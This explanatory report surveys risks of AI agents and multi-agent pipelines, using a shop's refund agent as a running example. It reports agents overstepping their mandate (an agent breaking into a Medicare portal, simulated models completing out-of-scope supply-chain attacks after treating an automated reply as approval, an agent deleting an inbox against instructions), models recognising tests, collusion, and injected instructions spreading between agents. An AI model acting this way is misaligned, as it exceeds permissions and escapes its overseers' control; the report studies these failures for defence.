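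An unsafe instruction may also come from the user the agent is supposed to obey. In *Boiling the Frog*, a simulated employee begins with harmless edits to office files and later asks for a risky one. Bisconti and colleagues ran 157 such sequences, some of them harmless throughout for comparison, and counted a failure only if the agent actually left a file in an unsafe state. Across nine models, 44.4% of the risky requests succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worst, at 92.9%. (This is not a success rate for hidden text, since the request came openly from the user.)

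The harness greatly changed the results for some models. GPT-5.3 had a rate of 3.8% when it ran in a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but it also did less of the harmless work. Bisconti and colleagues observe that a system that does nothing is safe only in a trivial sense. The shop would therefore also need to know how many legitimate refunds still went through.

### Actions beyond the mandate

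Some agents do things that nobody asked them to do. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the break-in in September. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

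The shop's permission settings would not have covered a case like Medicare's. A £50 limit restricts a tool that the shop has given the agent. An agent that breaks into a system gains access that nobody gave it, so its permissions no longer describe everything it can reach. Faulty settings can also let an agent reach systems it was not authorised to use. Help Net Security reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's security tests, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the open internet.

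The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tried to measure such behaviour. Help Net Security reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, in a simulation that touched no live systems. AISI gave the model a security task with a limited scope, and in 29.2% of runs it completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against simulated targets outside that scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The 29.2% is not an estimate for the product that customers use, because AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, a major safeguard that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

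GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employee told to "use your best judgement" might also think she has some latitude. But Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and vague instructions can't explain those attacks.

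AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model that sees signs that it is in a simulation may attack more freely than it would outside one, or behave better than usual because it is being tested. AISI says only that it is possible the model would attempt such an attack outside a simulation. The problem may grow with newer models. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those with agents, but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

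### Three causes of one wrong payment

Suppose the shop raises its agent's limit to £500, and the agent refunds £400 for the £40 kettle. The bank statement would not show why. The agent may have misread the price, which is incompetence. A sentence in the customer's message may have led it to pay more, which means somebody hijacked it. Or the shop may have told it to close as many complaints as possible by five o'clock, and it overpaid because that closes them quickly. In that case, the agent pursued its assigned goal past limits the shop assumed it would respect.

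The shop can often tell these causes apart by rerunning the claim with one thing changed. If the overpayment disappears when staff remove the suspicious sentence, hijacking is the likely cause. If it disappears when they present the price more clearly, the agent probably misread the price. If the agent can state the correct price and the rule against overpaying but still overpays when it has a target to meet, the goal is the more likely cause. AISI's rewritten instructions were a test of this last kind. A single rerun proves little, because the model's output varies from run to run.

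Real incidents can be hard to classify. Bisconti and colleagues cite a security researcher at Meta who reported that an agent began deleting her inbox although she had told it to wait for approval. The agent may have lost track of her instruction in a long context, or put clearing the inbox ahead of the instruction. Likewise, the confirmed facts show that the agent broke into the Medicare portal, but not why.

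These failures need different remedies. A more capable model should misread fewer prices. Separating instructions from data makes hijacking harder but doesn't stop an agent from overstepping in pursuit of its own task. Greater capability may make overstepping worse. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in AISI's simulation, but its completion rate doesn't show whether it didn't attempt them or couldn't carry them out. The shop should therefore repeat its tests of the agent's limits whenever it changes the model, even if the new one makes fewer mistakes with refunds.

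## Pipelines of several agents

The refund agent both reads strangers' messages and pays out money, which makes it worth hijacking. If the shop splits the job, the agent that reads complaints doesn't need the power to pay. A second agent can compare the claim with the order, and a third, which never reads the customer's words, can issue the refund. Splitting a job also lets agents work in parallel and gives each one less text to keep track of. But the agents have to pass information to one another, and it can be incomplete or wrong.

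### Four designs

Most pipelines use one of four simple designs or combine several of them. The shop could apply any of them to refunds.

| Design | How it handles a claim | What crosses the hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | One agent takes in the claim, the next checks it, the next pays | Each agent's output, to the next agent |
| Orchestrator with workers | One agent divides up a complicated complaint and assigns the parts | Instructions to the workers, and results back |
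| Parallel agents with merged answers | Three agents assess the same claim separately, and a program takes the majority answer | Finished answers only |
| Worker with a checker | One agent drafts a decision, and another approves it or returns it | The draft, and a verdict or corrections back |

In a fixed sequence, the intake agent could pass on the customer's whole message, a summary or a form with set fields. Reid and colleagues rate forms among the most effective protections. In one of their examples, a chatbot sends a booking agent a prose request for a trip to Sydney. The request doesn't mention a departure airport or a class of travel, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Empty fields in a form would make the agent stop and ask for the missing details. But forms can lose information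 too. If the shop's form has no field for injuries, a customer's remark that the cracked lid cut her hand may never reach anyone.

Workers under an orchestrator generally receive only their own part of the task, so they can't detect whether the orchestrator has divided it badly. Parallel agents exchange nothing before they answer, so they can't copy one another's mistakes. A checker can compare a draft only with the information it receives. For example, a checker that receives only the reply to a customer can correct its tone, but it needs the order record to detect that the refund should be £40.

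### Agents and tools

An agent that calls the old fraud model is still a single agent, because the fraud model returns a score and stops. A worker agent receives a goal and runs its own loop, with its own instructions and its own record of the job so far, and it chooses its steps and when to finish. The orchestrator's software may list the worker as a tool and call it in the same way as a search, so the shop should check whether a second loop runs behind the call. A worker told to "sort out this order" may do anything its own tools allow, while a search can only return results.

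Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They count a system as a single agent if one loop does all the planning and acting, even if it uses tools or reviews its own work, so an agent that rereads its draft does not count as a separate worker and checker.

A program that always has a model extract an order number and then draft a reply contains no agents, because nothing runs in a loop. A mistake in the first step can still carry over to the second, but the program is easier to test than a pipeline of agents.

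### Errors and conflicts between agents

The Gradient Institute, the Australian organisation behind the 2026 government study, examined pipelines in an earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). The report describes six failure modes that can occur even when one organisation controls every agent. Its worked examples are invented, and it doesn't estimate how often each failure happens or how much damage results.

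Communication between agents can fail because one agent leaves something out or the next misinterprets the message. In one example, an agent that manages an electricity grid correctly reports that a substation is "stable", which to engineers means that it's no longer about to fail. A publicity agent takes the word in its everyday sense and wrongly announces that people can use power normally again. Thousands of households switch on their appliances, and the still-fragile substation fails.

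Agents can also act without accounting for what other agents know or are about to do, which the report calls deficient theory of mind. For example, a sales agent predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles and tells two other agents. The stock agent orders enough consoles to meet demand at the current price, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250%. Customers stop buying because of the higher price, just as the consoles arrive.

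Sometimes the agents' instructions conflict, and the report calls the result mixed motive dynamics. For example, one agent has to keep products in stock, and another has to minimise the cash tied up in unsold goods. When the stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders and then requires the finance chief's approval for any above $10,000. The stock agent responds by splitting its orders into lots of $9,999. A more capable model might find this workaround sooner, so the company would do better to change the agents' targets than to upgrade the model.

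A cascading failure starts with one error that later agents accept as fact. Suppose a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent buys materials for that number, a planning agent books overtime, and a logistics agent hires trucks. The wrong figure now looks well supported because the company has orders, shifts and trucks to match it. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's test of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. A company therefore shouldn't rely on a final critic to correct early errors.

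Conformity bias occurs when agents discussing a question adopt one another's mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents in a fixed sequence gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. These individual cases show that such failures occur, but not how common they are. Hiding the agents' answers from one another until all have voted would reduce the pressure to agree.

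### Votes and shared faults

The remaining failure mode is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs. In a hypothetical example from the 2025 report, five fraud-detection agents adapted from a single model all miss a new kind of fraud, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe. Shared failures are especially damaging when parallel agents vote on an answer, because voting only helps if the agents make different mistakes.

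Suppose three checkers each misjudge 10% of claims, and the shop follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

Now suppose that half of all claims expose a fault the checkers share, such as trouble reading photographed receipts, and that on those claims the checkers are either all right or all wrong. Each checker still errs on 10% of the claims in each half. The majority is wrong on 10% of the claims in the first half and 2.8% of those in the second, so the overall error rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%.

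| Number of checkers | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if the checkers act as one on half of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |

Voting still lowers the rate in the right-hand column, but adding checkers cannot bring it below 5%. The shop would also overestimate its safety if it multiplied the error rates together, as it might for mechanical parts that fail independently.

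Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

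These percentages can't be used directly in the voting example, because they measure how often two models' wrong answers match when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably agree on those too. Matching errors still matter in a vote among several options, because three identical wrong answers win a vote that three different ones would split.

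*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives some evidence on how often models are wrong together. All 37 models tested answered the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If the models had erred independently, even at a rate of 50% each, the expected number of such questions would be close to zero. However, some questions are hard for everyone, and a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

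Buying models from different companies only partly prevents shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A buyer who picks the three best models on the market may therefore get three that share many faults. But adding weaker models can lower performance. In a small test of web research, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that orchestrated teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model.

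A newer test casts doubt on voting itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting didn't always select it. Shared errors probably don't explain the whole result, since every model had an equal vote and the weaker ones could outvote the best. To use the best model alone, the shop would have to know in advance which one it was, but testing the models on its own claims to find out would be better than relying on a vote.

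The same problem affects a worker with a checker. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Suppose the shop's worker makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions. A checker that catches 80% of them misses two. If the checker shares the fault that caused five of the mistakes, it misses those five, and if it catches 80% of the rest, it misses six in total. A line of ordinary code that compares the refund with the price in the order database would be a better check on the amount, because it doesn't share the model's faults.

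Some researchers remain optimistic about redundancy. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes dividing work into small steps and using consensus among agents to make each step reliable. This could work well where the agents' errors are nearly independent, but anyone who adopts it needs to measure how often the agents fail together as well as how often each one fails.

### Failures in recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies traces, or records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The traces cover more than 200 tasks, and six expert annotators helped analyse them. The paper identifies 14 failure modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the share of failures in each category.

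| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | An agent ignores a requirement, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or drifts off the task |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Nobody checks the result properly |

Not every failure in the table comes from using several agents. A single agent can also ignore a requirement, repeat a step or skip a check. Only the middle row, a little over a third of the failures, is mainly about agents dealing with one another.

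Classifying failures also requires judgement. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that the human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled the 1,642 traces in a later version of the dataset. Cemri and colleagues report that their automated labels agreed well with human ones. But *MAESTRO* (2026) tested a wider set of model judges on a different collection of runs and found that they could disagree about why the same run had failed. The exact percentages are therefore less dependable than the list of failure modes.

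In the blog post *Why Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail (and How to Build Ones That Don't)*, Pan (2025) reports failure rates of 41% to 86.7% in the larger dataset. Pan also claims that most deployed multi-agent systems fail within weeks, but benchmark runs can't establish this. The failure rates also don't show what the extra agents contributed, because a single agent might have failed on the same tasks.

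It's less clear how far better models would help. The models in the study included GPT-4 and Claude 3, now several generations old. As quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models would be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy", and that systems would also need good organisation. That seems doubtful for some failures, since a stronger model should ignore fewer requirements, but right for others, since no model can act on a fact that the previous agent never passed on. Clearer instructions have limits too. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version of the study found that refining the agents' roles and orchestration was not enough by itself.

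### One agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues tested whether extra agents help by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to four kinds of team, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. One team had an orchestrator and workers, and another had agents working in parallel. In a debating team, every agent could message every other. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also allowed some direct messages between workers. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks.

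The table gives the average share of tasks that three of the designs completed.

| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator with workers | Parallel agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 28% | 35% |

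Teams did much better than the single agent at financial analysis and much worse at planning. The orchestrated team completed 80.8% more of the financial tasks, while the parallel agents completed 70% fewer of the planning tasks. Debating teams had small leads in web research (35%) and office work (66%). The average change over all the benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, which hides these large differences between tasks.

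The agents' records suggest that the results differed because financial analysis was easier to divide among agents. One agent could study regulation and news, another could read company filings, and another could assess the effect on operations. Each did useful work without waiting for the others. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object. The orchestrated team invented extra jobs, such as having a separate agent check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used part of its limited budget on messages about them.

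The shop can naturally divide a complaint about a damaged kettle, a late delivery and a disputed card payment into three investigations. A £40 refund is less suited to this because the payment depends on the check, which depends on the order.

The parallel agents did badly partly because the experiment's final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The result suggests that collecting answers without checking them is risky, but the experiment didn't test the three voting checkers.

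Kim, Gu and colleagues report that parallel agents amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. On average in the study, parallel agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification figure had no significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination. The failure rates are therefore more useful for assessing risk.

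The study also proposes a rule of thumb that if a single agent already completes more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make things worse. The rule fits the planning and software results, and it matched 94% of the cases in a check on the software and command-line benchmarks. But the debating teams improved on office work, where the single agent already completed 63%. The threshold also comes from an interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents that was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many effects. A separate finding, that systems tend to do well on tasks that single agents do well on, did hold up in their checks. The shop could use 45% as a reminder to test a single agent first, but not as a cut-off.

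The equal budget keeps a team from winning just by doing more computing, but it leaves each agent in a large team with little room to reason. A company willing to pay for more computing might get better results from a team than the study did, but it would also have to accept more steps. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, compared with 27.7 for orchestrated teams and 44.3 for hybrid ones. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so each is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest.

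Newer work on team size is somewhat more favourable to teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested groups of agents that build web applications and found that each agent processed the least text in groups of about eight. In larger groups, coordination added more text than dividing the work saved. Kim, Gu and colleagues had found that, on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four left each agent little capacity for reasoning, although one of their models did best with seven. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Eight agents may each process less text than a single agent but more in total, and processing less text per agent doesn't show that the application works.

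### Two applications and two risk scores

Task completion rates don't measure how dangerous a system is, so attacks on agents need separate tests. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) red-teamed a single-agent application and a multi-agent one, meaning they attacked them to find weaknesses. They generated 120 hostile scenarios for each of seven kinds of risk, such as leaking private data or misusing tools. A language model scored the responses, and the researchers reviewed the most serious findings by hand. Averaged over four underlying models, the single-agent application scored 29.5 and the multi-agent one scored 40.5, where higher means riskier.

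The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of using more agents, because the two applications differed in almost every other way too. The single agent was a restaurant receptionist that took bookings. The multi-agent application was a stock adviser with three agents, built by different people with a different framework and tools. The biggest gap was in privacy, where the receptionist scored 37.5 and the adviser 65. The adviser may have leaked more because its agents passed data among themselves, but attackers could also ask it for different things because it handled customers' investments rather than table bookings. The two applications scored the same on governance, which covers agents that pursue the wrong goal.

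One model crashed during the access-control tests of the stock adviser, and the researchers counted its score as zero, as if it had resisted every attack. Correcting this error would raise the adviser's average for access control from 11.25 to 15 and slightly widen the overall gap between the two applications. The multi-agent adviser would still score below the receptionist's 18.75 for access control, so it was not worse on every measure.

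Kumar and colleagues conclude that a system's architecture matters more than its underlying model. But they tested each architecture in only one application, so they can't separate its effect from the effects of the job, tools or data. They also work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor with a commercial interest in alarming results, though that is no reason to dismiss the weaknesses they found. A useful comparison would test one agent and then three on the shop's refund job, with the same model, customer records, payment limit and attacks.

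### Use in mid-2026

Businesses tend to use much simpler pipelines than the ones researchers test. Deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside coding, and Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a company use explicit protocols to link agents across several business functions, such as sales, stock and finance. The conflict over $9,999 orders therefore involves a kind of system that these companies had not yet built.

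In the customer-service systems that route queries to specialist agents, the router usually hands off a query once, without any discussion between the agents, and often only one agent is active at a time. The specialist receives the whole original query, sometimes with a form filled in by the router, so little context is lost. The companies accept less flexibility in return for control.

Agents can also interact outside a pipeline, for example when two employees' assistants edit the same document, calendar or code. Nobody designed that hand-off, so it has no set format and nothing checks it.

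## Agentic systems that no single designer controls

A customer with a cracked kettle can send her own AI agent to complain. The shop's refund agent then deals with software that the shop didn't choose and can't inspect. Nobody designed the exchange as a whole, because the shop designed one agent and another company designed the other.

### Three marks of the stage

Three features help distinguish an agentic system from a pipeline. Its agents carry memory, an identity or unfinished tasks from one job to the next. They choose some of their own interactions, and they deal with some agents that someone else controls.

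Under the definition used here, a system must have persistence and at least one of the other two marks. An agent that remembers a dispute with one supplier on Monday may treat another supplier differently on Tuesday, and a test of a single conversation wouldn't reveal this effect. The table applies the marks to four systems.

| System | Agents persist | They choose interactions | Some answer to someone else | Stage |
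|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's 200 claims agents, with memory and fixed hand-offs | Yes | No | No | Four |
| A firm's ten agents, which pick colleagues to consult | Yes | Yes | No | Five |
| A shop's stock agent, which must order from one supplier's agent | Yes | No | Yes | Five |
| A coding assistant that starts helpers and deletes them after the job | No | Yes | No | Close to five |

The number of agents is not one of the marks. If the 200 claims agents form a line, they have 199 hand-offs, and engineers can test each one. If any of the 200 could contact any other, messages could take 200 × 199 = 39,800 routes, not counting the different orders in which agents might use them. Even the ten agents in the second row have 90 possible routes.

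Abuadbba and colleagues include organisational boundaries in their definition of multi-agent AI. Their definition covers most of the examples people worry about, but it excludes the ten agents in the second row.

A few systems already qualify as stage five. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, an experiment by the non-profit Sage in which agents with persistent memory have shared an environment for over a year. When Sage asked them to interact with agents elsewhere, they built a public contact page with files that other agents could read, and they revised its conventions when exchanges went badly. Agents have also started to make purchases that involve several firms. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to complete a purchase through Mastercard, and the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made it.

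### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common agreement, such as a marketplace's terms. In an open environment, agents interact without a shared authority, and any common standards are voluntary.

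| Tier | What the shop can see | What the shop can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Every agent's instructions, messages and records | Any agent, or all of them |
| Federated | Its own agents, and whatever the agreement makes other members share | Its own agents; for anyone else's, it needs the other member or the marketplace |
| Open | Its own agents, and whatever a stranger's agent sends | Its own side of the exchange |

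At the first boundary, between the shop and an outside supplier, the shop can see only half of the evidence and can no longer undo a deal alone. Suppose its stock agent and the supplier's agent agree on delivery "by Friday", but one takes Friday to be the arrival date and the other the dispatch date. If the shop owned both agents, an engineer could compare their records, find the mismatch and cancel the order. With an outside supplier, the shop has only its own records, and once the kettles have been sent it has to negotiate or start a dispute. Both take people time, and the agents may meanwhile have made 50 more agreements with the same ambiguous wording.

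The agreement can restore some of what the shop lost. A marketplace can define "delivery", impose a cooling-off period and watch for patterns across all its members that no single member could see. It can also suspend an agent that breaks the rules.

At the second boundary, the shop loses the marketplace too. A stranger's agent might come from a careful company or a fraudster, and it can return under a new name after cheating. The shop may not be able to tell confusion from an attack. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to find the liars among them. Agents playing the liars won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced among competent human players. They also cite an experiment in which one persuasive adversary in a debate among agents cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Reid and colleagues advise companies to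 treat every stranger's agent as potentially hostile, which is sensible but gives up some of the benefit of dealing with strangers.

Agents are also starting to build the tools that other agents use. The UK AI Security Institute studied tools that agents can reach through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. According to Reid and colleagues, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Tools published by people can also be faulty, but the shop's agent may now rely on code that no person has read closely, offered through a directory that nobody reviews.

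The tiers describe who governs a system and don't correspond exactly to the five stages. The 200-agent claims pipeline and the ten agents that choose which other agents to work with both fall under singular governance, though the second group's behavior is much harder to predict. Being able to stop every agent also helps only if someone notices that they need to be stopped.

It's also not always clear when a company changes tier. Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a new tier through its own deployment decisions, but they also warn that a service built for human customers gains an outside agent as soon as one customer uses an agent to reach it. The warning fits the shop better, because the shop's only decision may have been to put a refund form on its website.

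### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures between agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for another. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high.

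Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with an experiment on giving way to an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right, which they describe as the American convention, and another to pull over to the left, which they describe as the Indian one. When paired, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%). Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The researchers deliberately gave the models incompatible habits, so the result isn't an estimate of crash rates. But it shows that two agents can each follow a good rule and still block the road, a failure that testing them separately would miss.

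Conflict is easiest to see with a shared resource. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and the fish they leave double each month, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 15 in the first month, only 25 remain. These grow to 50, so each agent can take 10 more before the lake is empty, for a total of 25 tonnes. Agents that took 10 a month would each have 30 tonnes after three months. But an agent that takes 15 while the others take 10 catches more that month, so each has a reason to overfish.

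GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, tested 15 language models on fishing, grazing and pollution problems in which agents share a limited resource. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced models kept the resource going only 54% of the time. The agents had neutral instructions, so they may have failed partly because nobody told them to conserve. A company could tell its own agents to conserve, but that would leave more fish for other companies' agents to catch.

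The evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues studied the effect on margins, the gap between pump and wholesale prices. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose 28% in markets with two competitors and 9% across all markets with any competition. Reid and colleagues, citing the same researchers, report a rise of roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. These algorithms were not language models, and they had no explicit channel for discussing prices.

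Pricing software at competing petrol stations can learn from its results to stop cutting prices, even if the stations never communicate. In a hypothetical example, two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10p, earning £100. If one cuts its price by 2p and takes all the customers, it earns £160 an hour until its rival matches the cut, after which each earns £80. A station whose rival takes ten hours to react earns an extra £600 in that time, while one whose rival reacts immediately loses £20 an hour.

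Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and reasoning, but they warn that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse. Their warning about collusion seems right for pricing, since a smarter agent would probably learn sooner that price cuts don't raise its profits.

They also list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to any of these failures. The shop examples below are hypothetical.

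| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something another needs | The supplier's agent has records of faulty lids and doesn't disclose them |
| Network effects | A small change in agents or links alters the whole group | One popular claims tool adds a wrong rule, and thousands of agents follow it |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards unwanted behaviour | Customers switch to whichever claims agent exaggerates most |
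| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two sellers' agents keep raising their prices in response to each other |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others can rely on | The shop's agent won't pay first, and the supplier's won't ship first |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | One agent finds order numbers, another writes claims, and together they can commit fraud |
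| Multi-agent security | Links between agents open new routes for attack | A customer's agent passes a hidden instruction to the shop's |

Even simple programs can form a system that no single designer controls. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until the price of a biology textbook reached about $24 million. If one seller's program sets its kettle price 1% below a rival's, and the rival's program sets its price 25% above the first seller's, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24. A £40 kettle passes £1,000 after 16 rounds, although neither rule looks absurd on its own.

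### A condition for spread

A bad instruction can spread between agents if it includes a request to pass it on. Suppose each affected agent sends the instruction to k others, and each recipient adopts it and passes it on with probability q. Each affected agent then affects kq others on average, so starting from one agent, the expected number of newly affected agents at step n is (kq)ⁿ. This number grows with each step if kq is above 1 and shrinks if kq is below 1.

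| With k = 5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| kq | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Newly affected at step 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Newly affected at step 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| Newly affected at step 10 | 0.001 | 58 |
| Total after 10 steps, including the first agent | 2 | 171 |

Tripling q therefore raises the average total more than 80-fold. But when kq is 1.5, about a third of faults that start in one agent still die out because the first few agents happen not to pass them on.

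The calculation assumes that every contact is new. In a finite group, affected agents increasingly reach others that already have the instruction, and growth slows. If contacts are random and the group is large, a fault that takes hold eventually reaches a share z of the agents, where:

z = 1 − e^(−kqz)

The last term is the share of agents that never receive a copy that works on them. For kq = 1.5, z is about 58%.

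It also assumes that all agents have the same k. Suppose instead that half of them reach one other agent and half reach nine, so the average is still five. Suppose also that the agents that reach nine others are nine times as likely to be reached themselves. A newly affected agent then reaches (1 × 1 + 9 × 9) ÷ 10 = 8.2 others on average. If q is 0.15, the simple average gives a kq of 0.75, which would mean that the fault dies out, but the true kq is 1.23, so the fault grows. The shop should therefore focus most on the agents that many others consult.

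The value of q may vary even more. Agents built on the same model tend to share errors, so an instruction that works on one may work on nearly all of them. An average q of 0.1 could mean that nine wordings in ten never work and the tenth always does, which would give the tenth a kq of 5. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone notices the fault and cleans the affected agents, which would lower the number of others each one reaches.

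Experiments show that such spread is possible. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that rose only with the logarithm of the network's size. The number of steps rises this slowly because the number of newly affected agents multiplies at each step. At kq = 1.5, ignoring repeat contacts, that number reaches 1,000 after about 17 steps and a million after about 34. Lee and Tiwari showed that plain text can also copy itself between agents.

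Reid and colleagues list several defences, most of which change either k or q. Restricting agents to approved channels lowers k. Filtering messages, or having other software rephrase them, lowers q. Giving agents fewer permissions leaves the spread unchanged but limits what each affected agent can do.

Nobody can calculate kq from the number of attacks alone. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers counted 506 attempts by people or agents to plant instructions. To estimate q, the researchers would also need to know how many agents read each post and how many obeyed it.

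Small errors can also build up as agents pass information along, even without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions from each version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of around 6% of the remaining correct answers each time.

### A simulated market and a live laboratory

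Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which agents for consumers deal with agents for businesses. It covers the whole purchase, from searching and asking questions to any negotiation and payment. Researchers can use it to compare agents with ideal behaviour and with markets that have no agents, and to test how much manipulation or bias changes what the agents buy.

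The comparison uses economic welfare, the total gain from trade. The price affects only how the customer and the seller divide that gain. Suppose a customer values one kettle at £60, and it costs its seller £35 to supply. She values another at £45, and it costs £30 to supply. The first sale creates £25 of welfare and the second creates £15. If a misleading description leads her agent to buy the second kettle instead of the first, welfare is £10 lower.

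Researchers can measure this loss in a simulation because they set the customers' preferences themselves. A real seller never knows exactly what a kettle is worth to a customer, or what she would have bought without the misleading description. But *Magentic Marketplace* uses synthetic customers and businesses, so a weakness found there doesn't show how much money real shoppers lose. The simulation is best suited to comparing two agents, or two sets of market rules, under the same conditions.

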